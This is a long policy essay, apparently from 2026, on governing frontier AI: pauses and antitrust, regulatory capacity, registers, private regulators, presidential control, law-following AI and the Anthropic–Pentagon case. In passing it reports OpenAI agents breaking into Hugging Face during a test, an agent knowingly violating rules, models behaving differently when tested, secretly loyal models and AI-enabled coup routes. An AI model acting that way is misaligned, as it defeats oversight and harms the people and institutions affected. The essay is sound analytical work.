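
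Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. AI companies have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes OpenAI's chief lobbyist, who saw no need for a waiver because his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

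The two sides are partly talking about different things, sharing safety information and agreeing to slow development. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. By the same logic, OpenAI could probably warn Google about a new way for agents to escape a test. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies' statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that they may not. In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

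Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet them, but a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. An act of Congress ordering every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days would be safer, because the companies would not need to agree with one another. It would also bind developers that refused to slow down voluntarily, though Trump could veto the bill.

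### The United States and China

An American statute would not bind Chinese developers. In September Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

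Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more vaguely that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough and that Washington had tightened its technology export controls days earlier.

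Neither government has promised to slow down. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had dismissed Amodei's plan in September as an attempt to hold China back. But if runaway agents from an American company broke into a Chinese ministry, a prompt warning through the alert channel might still keep Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for an attack by the US government.

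A promise to slow down would be hard to verify. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let its staff in. No international body has similar powers over AI. METR works inside American companies by invitation and has no right to enter a Chinese laboratory. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a data centre were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Until someone can carry out such inspections in both the United States and China, an agreement to slow down would leave the two countries with the incentives shown in the first table, where each gains by cheating.

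### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If AI does bring such cures, people will die during any pause who would otherwise have lived. The reply is that existing models remain available for medical research during a pause of two or three months, and that a serious accident could set the work back much further. The strength of this reply depends on how much each month of delay improves safety, which nobody has measured.

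A second objection is that rivals might not pause. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and six such waits could use up all of it. He would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. thezvi thinks the lead is larger and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. If Amodei's estimate is right, the objection is weak against a pause of a few weeks but strong against a year's delay that China does not share.

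Others worry about who would grant permission. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but ignores the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, does not want a few large companies to write the rules under an antitrust waiver. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also distrusts self-regulation but favours public rules.

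Amodei answers that the law should cover only frontier companies. His waiting period would also protect incumbents less than the critics suggest, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones and so mainly delays whoever is ahead. Mandatory testing is more open to abuse, because officials could block a model they disliked. A fixed wait gives them less discretion, but Amodei would let an agency extend it. That power would need an expiry date and prompt court review.

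## Building the capacity to regulate in advance

Amodei would let an agency extend the waiting period for a new model, but this only helps if the agency's staff can tell whether the model is dangerous. Hiring and equipping them takes years. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should therefore avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate later.

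### Between permissionless innovation and precaution

Winter and Bullock's strategy, radical optionality, rests on four premises. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that the capacity for that oversight takes years to build, so a government that waits until the technology arrives will be too late. Winter and Bullock do not defend the first premise, and the case for urgency is much weaker without it.

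Some libertarian writers, such as Adam Thierer, favour "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise relies on voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this view. They think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries kept burning dirtier fuels. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and AI may become as important in war. They add that a government caught unprepared may regulate more harshly and less competently than one that has had time to learn.

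The precautionary principle, in its strictest form, forbids an activity until its proponents prove it safe. This ignores the harm a ban can do. A more careful version holds that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would continue the research despite a ban, and that AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They prefer to assume that a new technology will do more good than harm, as most have in the past. That record is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to observe a technology that had caused it.

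They also doubt that officials can write good rules for dangers that have not yet appeared. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. Such rules are also hard to remove once companies and agencies have organised around them.

### What governments would build

To regulate AI, a government first needs information about it. It can require companies to publish facts about their models, which is a transparency duty, or to report them to a government office in confidence, which is a reporting duty. Because the reports are confidential, they can include trade secrets. A rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock compare the burden to sending one email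 every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Employees are another source of information about risks. California's SB 53 protects those who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who tell a suitable agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law. That broader protection matters because dangerous conduct may be legal. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think that releasing a model like it without warning would probably have broken no law.

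Governments would also have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more. The essay suggests a reserve corps of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. It also proposes security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a government cannot control how a model is used once a foreign state has copied it. Companies would have to meet these standards to win federal contracts. Public and independent bodies would test new models.

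Agencies rather than legislatures would define which models the rules cover. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have lowered the threshold without a new bill, as the European Commission can.

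Winter and Bullock want Congress to decide how to handle a problem before preempting state rules on that problem. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a premature ban on state rules would probably last for years with nothing to replace them.

Nearly all of these measures improve what the government knows. The essay leaves out broader emergency powers because a president could abuse them. A government that followed the essay's advice would learn of a danger sooner but might still need a new statute to stop it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fill that gap, but they carry the risk of abuse that Winter and Bullock wanted to avoid.

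### When building early pays

The strategy is radical because it calls for so much spending. Its proponents argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being useless, a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition would justify the cost a thousand times over.

An invented example shows what this depends on. An agency costs $100 million a year and takes two years to become useful. A danger may arise within four years. If it does, it is equally likely to arrive after one, two, three or four years, and a working agency would prevent $10 billion of damage. An agency started now would be ready in three of those four cases, and one started in a year would be ready in two. The table shows the average gain over four years, after costs.

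| Chance that the danger arises | 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | –$250m | $350m | $1,100m |
| Start in a year | –$200m | $200m | $700m |
| Wait a year, start only if the danger is certain | $94m | $470m | $940m |

Starting now costs $400 million whether or not the danger arises, and prevents an average of $7.5 billion of damage if it does, so it breaks even when the chance of danger is 5.3 per cent. Waiting a year saves $100 million but leaves the country unprotected in one more case out of four, which makes waiting the worse choice whenever the chance is above 4 per cent. Any chance high enough to justify building the agency is therefore high enough to justify starting now rather than in a year.

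Waiting looks better if the government will learn something in the meantime. In the last row, the government is assumed to know for certain after a year whether the danger will arise, and it pays for the agency only if it will. Waiting is then better than starting now unless the chance of danger is above about 14 per cent. No real government would learn that much in a year, and whatever it learned would depend on reporting duties and on staff who can test models, which are part of the capacity it was putting off. Even someone who thinks the danger unlikely therefore has good reason to start with the cheap measures that gather information.

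In this example, a 5 per cent chance of danger would not quite justify starting now, but Winter and Bullock consider much larger losses. If the agency could prevent $1 trillion of damage, a chance of about one in 1,900 would be enough to justify it.

### Registers of models and agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country, so that its government can find out what it is regulating. Developers would report how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, how large the model is, which tests they ran and what they know about its abilities and risks. The information would stay confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test. When Hadfield and two co-authors first proposed this in 2023, they set the threshold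 just above GPT-4, then the largest available model. They chose that threshold to mark the limit of the government's knowledge and did not claim that models became dangerous at that point.

Business customers would help enforce the scheme. Companies would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, perhaps automatically each time their software uses the model. If officials suspended the registration, customers would have to stop using the model almost immediately. This would also make the scheme enforceable against foreign developers who want to sell in the country.

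Hadfield would allow suspension after the discovery of "significant enough risks". A law would have to define that phrase and give companies a quick way to challenge a suspension in court. The scheme is also weaker against models that nobody sells, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Registering AI agents would make it clear who is legally responsible for them. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has proposed testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website. Such an agent might order goods, hire people and set prices for months with little supervision. If it cheated a supplier, the supplier would need to know whom to sue. Corporate law already requires companies to register an address and name someone to receive court papers. Hadfield proposes a similar law for agents, which would link each one to a responsible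 person or company in a public register. Businesses would have to check the register before dealing with an agent, so an agent that lost its registration could no longer trade.

Registration would be more useful for contracts than for break-ins. Hugging Face had no transaction with OpenAI's agents in which it could have checked their registration, and an agent that gets around security controls may not identify itself. Investigators would still need technical evidence to trace it, as the researchers did after the attack on RubyGems.

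### Private regulators under licence

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also propose "regulatory markets". Governments often do not know which tests or safeguards an AI developer should use, because companies hold most of the knowledge. When lawmakers leave these details to industry, companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. Under the proposal, the government would set an acceptable level of risk and license several private regulators to work out how to meet it. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements.

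For example, the government could prohibit AI models from making it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than it already is without AI. A private regulator would design tests for this, examine its clients' models and require changes. Officials would check whether the regulator's methods worked and could suspend or revoke its licence if they did not. A regulator with better or cheaper methods would win more clients, so investors would have a reason to fund research into testing.

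American stockbrokers already have a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve the rules. But FINRA has no competitor, so closing it would leave a large gap. Hadfield wants several regulators so that the threat to revoke a regulator's licence is believable.

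The danger is that developers will hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator that fails to meet the government's standard would lose its licence and all its clients. She also thinks private regulators would probably be no easier for industry to capture than public ones, since politicians need campaign money and officials often hope for jobs in the companies they regulate.

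That reply works where failures are frequent enough to count, as with accidents involving self-driving cars, but much less well for rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and those of a lenient one have a 2 per cent chance. Over three years, the strict regulator has a 98.5 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one 94 per cent. The government could not tell them apart by results and would have to judge their methods, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply. Before the 2008 financial crisis, several competing credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated, gave top grades to mortgage securities that later failed.

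The small number of frontier developers makes this worse, because a private regulator might have only one or two clients and be unable to afford losing either. Having every developer pay into a common fund and the government assign regulators to companies would reduce the pressure, but it would also give up much of the competition that Hadfield wants. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act resemble her private regulators and would face the same pressure if the companies they judged could choose and replace them.

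### Deciding when to act

The capacity to regulate is of little use if nobody agrees on when to use it. Bullock (2026), restating the strategy, concedes that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. There is nearly always a reason to wait for more evidence, and a government could keep waiting until it is too late.

The original essay mentions one partial remedy, rules that take effect only after a specified event. For example, a legislature could require government approval for a model's release once independent testers found that the model could shut down a power grid without human help. But choosing the event in advance means predicting which danger will matter, and Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at such predictions. An agency with the power to add triggering events could correct a poor first choice, provided that each addition expired unless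 the legislature approved it.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without any such rule in place. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's own testing centre seems to have examined one of the models days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little effect.

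The opposite worry is that officials will use new powers too readily or against the wrong people. Winter and Bullock answer that test laboratories and reporting duties are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should oversee the agencies. The first answer is convincing for most of the measures they list, but less so for an agency that can decide which companies the law covers, or for a register that can be used to cut off customers' access to a model.

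Suppose the agency in the example above also had powers that officials might use to punish a law-abiding company. If the chance of this were 5 per cent and the damage $5 billion, the average cost would rise by $250 million, and starting now would break even at 8.7 per cent instead of 5.3. The argument for spending almost without limit therefore applies only to measures that cost nothing but money. Powers that could do serious harm need a separate justification, however large the danger they are meant to prevent.

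### The British and American institutes

The British government has come closer than the American one to following Winter and Bullock's advice. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until recently.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
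|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £60m planned (about $80m) | $10m, plus about $5m from a federal loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
| Director | Interim | Acting, after two departures in 2026 |
| Publishes its findings | Yes | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Direct power over developers | None | None |

DSIT, the British technology ministry, has planned the same £60 million for every year to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million ($161 million in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), but press reports do not give the period it covers. The budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

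The American centre's $10 million is no more than it received in either of the two previous years. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

The money seems to make a difference. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that the American centre did. But the American centre employs some of the government's best technical experts, and its problems are partly political. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials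 had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor left after three months.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. If the White House ignored half of the warnings from the agency in the example, the agency would prevent half as much damage, and the chance of danger needed for it to break even would double to nearly 11 per cent.

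### Presidential control after Trump v. Slaughter

The United States traditionally protected experts from politics by putting them on independent commissions, whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court largely closed off that option on 29 June 2026, two months after Winter and Bullock published their essay. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it overruled a 1935 precedent and held, 6 to 3, that Trump was entitled to fire two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 without giving a cause that the law recognised.

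According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the same reasoning probably applies to any commission that makes binding rules for companies, decides cases against them or sues them. An effective AI regulator would do at least one of these. On the same day, the Court upheld for-cause removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but Congress cannot just put an AI regulator there. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the Court barred Congress from giving the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy.

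The Court reasons that voters can hold a president responsible for what officials do only if he can dismiss them. This is a serious argument against leaving decisions about AI to experts whom nobody elected. But voters judge a president at most once every four years, which is a long time in a rapid transition. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to keep agencies from abusing their powers. After the ruling, an agency is less able to resist when the White House itself is responsible for the abuse.

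The ruling changed little for CAISI, which was already part of a department under the president's control. Private regulators would also face political pressure, because the president could direct the officials who grant and revoke their licences.

Congress could still require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or votes from both parties, before it acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting, which would be a serious problem in an emergency. Congress could instead separate testing from enforcement. The Court left open whether officials who exercise no executive power can keep their protection from dismissal. An institute that only tested models and published the results might qualify, while officials answerable to the president made the rules and brought lawsuits. The Court did not define executive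 power, so lawmakers could not be sure that this arrangement would survive a legal challenge. They could also set a legal deadline for publishing test results, with security-sensitive details going to Congress in confidence. A president could still dismiss the institute's director, but concealing an unwelcome result would then be illegal.

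## AI systems in government and limits on executive power

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president can dismiss the heads of most agencies that regulate companies. But he still depends on government employees and soldiers to audit taxpayers, search houses and move battalions, and they can refuse. If obedient AI systems took over their jobs, he would no longer need their cooperation.

### How soldiers and civil servants limit a ruler

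O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, explains why officials resist unlawful orders. They have varied values and rarely want exactly what the president wants. They also have their own duty to obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it, whereas the Supreme Court has given presidents broad immunity for official acts. Officials therefore have good reason to refuse, delay or report an unlawful order. An AI system has no fear of prison and no reputation to protect, so it may simply obey unless its designers decide otherwise. O'Keefe calls such systems "scalable subordinates" because one could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

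The chance that someone refuses or reports an unlawful operation depends on how many people it needs as well as on their courage. Suppose it needs 50 officials, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 92 per cent. If copies of one AI model do all 50 jobs, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance falls to about 5 per cent, or to zero if the model always obeys. The real protection from human officials is weaker than the 92 per cent figure suggests, because officials influence one another and a report achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, but a ruler who depends on them still has to keep many people quiet.

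The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein addressed the same shift in a 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes his argument that automated systems could act as a presidential "oracle" across the agencies and reduce the role of human deliberation. Some people would welcome this because voters elect the president, not the officials who obstruct him. That is a fair argument against officials who block lawful policies, but it does not justify removing their ability to refuse unlawful orders.

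People still do most of the government's work. In April 2026, the federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The count does not measure how much power any of these systems has. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies. Slow adoption has costs, but it gives lawmakers some time to set limits before AI systems replace many officials.

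### Routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power illegitimately. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him. Someone with access to an AI system's training could give it a secret loyalty that would stay hidden until the system held an important position. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else could respond. A leader who already holds office could also use AI to escape the limits set by elections and courts.

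Much AI safety research aims at alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that alignment is not enough, because a perfectly aligned system could help someone stage a coup. Outsiders might not notice in time, because government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping data on how officials use their models, and legislators often lack the access or expertise to find out.

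### One unlawful order

O'Keefe and several co-authors have proposed law-following AI as a partial remedy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines it as AI agents designed to refuse "illegal orders and illegal means". Such an agent would refuse an order to commit a crime, and it would also refuse to carry out a lawful order by criminal means, which OpenAI's agents may have used when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

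Suppose a White House aide tells the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit 200 people who gave money to the opposition. A 1998 federal law makes it a crime for the president or his staff to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, and an IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. Officials resisted such orders even before that law. In 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the IRS a list of George McGovern's supporters to investigate. The IRS head consulted the Treasury secretary and locked the list in a safe.

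| | Human official | Obedient agent | Law-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | May refuse, delay or comply | Starts 200 audits | Refuses |
| Who finds out | The inspector general, if the official reports it | Nobody, unless someone reads the records | The inspector general, if the agent must report it |
| What the aide can try next | Find a more willing official | Nothing more is needed | Reword the order or use another model |

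A law-following agent that refuses unlawful orders but tells nobody is much less useful than an honest official. If each rewording of an order had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the agent, an aide who tried 200 times would have an 87 per cent chance of success. A human official would become suspicious long before then. The agent therefore needs a duty to report unlawful orders and must keep records that the aide cannot delete. The law must also stop the aide from switching to a model that would obey.

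A more careful aide could avoid giving an openly unlawful order. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, all lawfully collected, and searches them for crimes, of which it would probably find thousands. A malicious government could then investigate its opponents and ignore its friends. Each investigation might look lawful on its own, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out.

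### Building and testing law-following systems

Law-following AI is part of a wider research programme called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways designers can use law. They can make AI systems obey the content of legal rules. They can adapt the methods judges use to interpret rules, so that systems have a principled way to handle cases their designers did not foresee. They can also borrow legal concepts to make systems more reliable and easier to trust. For example, an AI assistant could have a duty to its user similar to a trustee's duty to act in a beneficiary's interest.

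Law's main attraction is its legitimacy. In a democracy, legislators make the law in public and voters can replace them, whereas AI companies write most of the rules for their models. Designers still have to decide which law applies. If an American agency runs an AI agent on a server in Ireland and the agent reads a German's emails, three countries' laws may apply. Designers must also decide how to interpret the law and how certain they need to be that the agent will obey it. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a "lower bound", to which developers would add other safeguards.

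Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes unpublished benchmarks that check whether agents engage in insider trading, write deceptive marketing material or use copyrighted work without permission. In some cases, telling an agent to comply with the relevant law made it break the law less often. Kolt gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The tests concern business conduct, which is a poor guide to how a model would respond to an unlawful order from a government official.

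Good test scores would not prove how a model will behave in use either, because models often recognise a test and behave differently in it. An agent can also recognise that an action is probably a violation and take it anyway, as one of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Kolt relates this problem to an old distinction in legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that to understand the law, one should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about avoiding punishment. H. L. A. Hart argued that people in a working legal system also treat the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. Punishment may not deter an AI agent, so designers would need to build agents that treat the law as such a standard. However, these agents may look identical to ones that care only about avoiding punishment until they have a chance to break the law unseen.

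AI companies could start by giving the law higher priority in the rules they write for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does not list obeying the law among its "hard constraints". Amodei has said that, in principle, every AI model's constitution could begin with the same section, which would take precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could require models to obey the law.

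### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought in court over limits on military AI. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the department began asking it in September 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control.

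The department refused these terms. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two federal laws. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, the label had usually applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it.

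The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. The law behind that designation covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that this did not describe a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

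On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority also cited occasions when the model had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as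 supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

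The ban remains in force in the meantime. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department was not using Claude for "war activities". But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

The Pentagon's complaint is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that software will work in battle, and voters did not choose Anthropic to decide which weapons the country may have. But the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without restricting what its contractors use. A supplier that can lose much of its defence business for setting a condition is unlikely to be a strong check on the government, and a rival may accept the contract without the condition.

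The appeals court's reasoning could also affect law-following AI. A developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders is changing what the product will do, and under this ruling a good motive might not protect the developer. The department says it wants only lawful uses, so it would find such a refusal hard to criticise openly, but it could still argue that the developer had misread the law. A statute requiring AI agents to refuse unlawful orders would protect developers much better.

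Such a statute would not replace Anthropic's two conditions, because some of what the company refused may be legal. For example, the government might be able to watch large numbers of Americans using only data it had lawfully bought or collected. Goodwin and Salem (2026) warn in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that government dependence on private AI moves such policy choices into procurement contracts, where the public has no say.

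### Consent from Congress

O'Keefe wants Congress to make these choices. The US Senate must already confirm the heads of government departments. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, he argues, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. Under his proposal, Congress would list the uses of AI that most threaten liberty, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Using AI in these areas would be illegal unless Congress approved the specific system.

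To get approval, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and a list of who could use it for what. Congress could demand changes before passing an ordinary law to allow the system. It could make the approval expire after a year, for instance, or end automatically if officials removed a safeguard. Narrow AI tools and tests of new systems would not need this approval. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the rules could face civil and criminal penalties.

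This proposal has a clear advantage over most attempts to limit a president, because gridlock in Congress leaves the ban in place instead of giving the president more power. But the ban could keep a useful system out of service for years, since Congress passes so few laws. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and often deadlocked. He proposes a new technical office to advise it, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that members would not have to rely on the executive's account of a system.

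The exemption for testing is a risk because a trial that uses real people's data can do as much harm as full deployment. The worst AI break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent abuse of the exemption. A limit on the number of people affected would help.

Enforcement is harder because the president controls federal prosecutors and can pardon officials who break federal law on his behalf. Letting citizens sue would help, but they would first have to find out that the government had used AI against them. Congress could therefore require each system to send records directly to congressional staff, which would make illegal use easier to detect even if the Justice Department did nothing.

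### Unclear, slow and unjust law

Any agent that follows the law must work out what the law is. In the Anthropic case, experienced judges disagreed about the word "manipulate", so no agent could have known in March how the courts would rule. An agent that focused on the words of a statute might accept an order that an agent focused on the statute's purpose would refuse. O'Keefe admits that agents will also be good at finding loopholes, and exploiting a loophole is legal by definition. He therefore thinks an agent in government also needs good "character", which Congress could judge as it judges a nominee's.

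A partial solution is for an agent to refuse clear violations and refer doubtful cases to a person, which would keep some people in the chain of command. This would work only if the president could not easily replace those people with loyalists, who could approve whatever the agent referred to them.

Courts can settle unclear points, but often too late. The appeals court ruled on Anthropic's designation 206 days after Hegseth made it, although it had agreed to expedite the case. If change were ten times faster, those 206 days would contain more than five years of change at today's pace. Judges can act faster when they are willing to give an interim answer, as Judge Lin did in blocking the other designation within about three weeks. But even three weeks is too long if soldiers or AI systems have already arrested the opposition. If they refuse the order at the start, they can prevent harm that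 no court could undo.

Governments could also use AI to enforce bad laws too strictly. Today many minor offences go unpunished because police and officials have limited time. Kolt fears that AI could make "perfect enforcement" possible, with every small violation detected and penalised. People might no longer be able to resist an unjust law through civil disobedience, and those who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before their challenge could be heard.

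This objection applies mainly to using AI to police citizens. A law-following agent has to obey the law itself, but it doesn't have to look for other people's violations. The objection still reveals a limit of law-following AI. A human official can delay an order that is cruel but legal, whereas an agent designed only to follow the law would carry it out.

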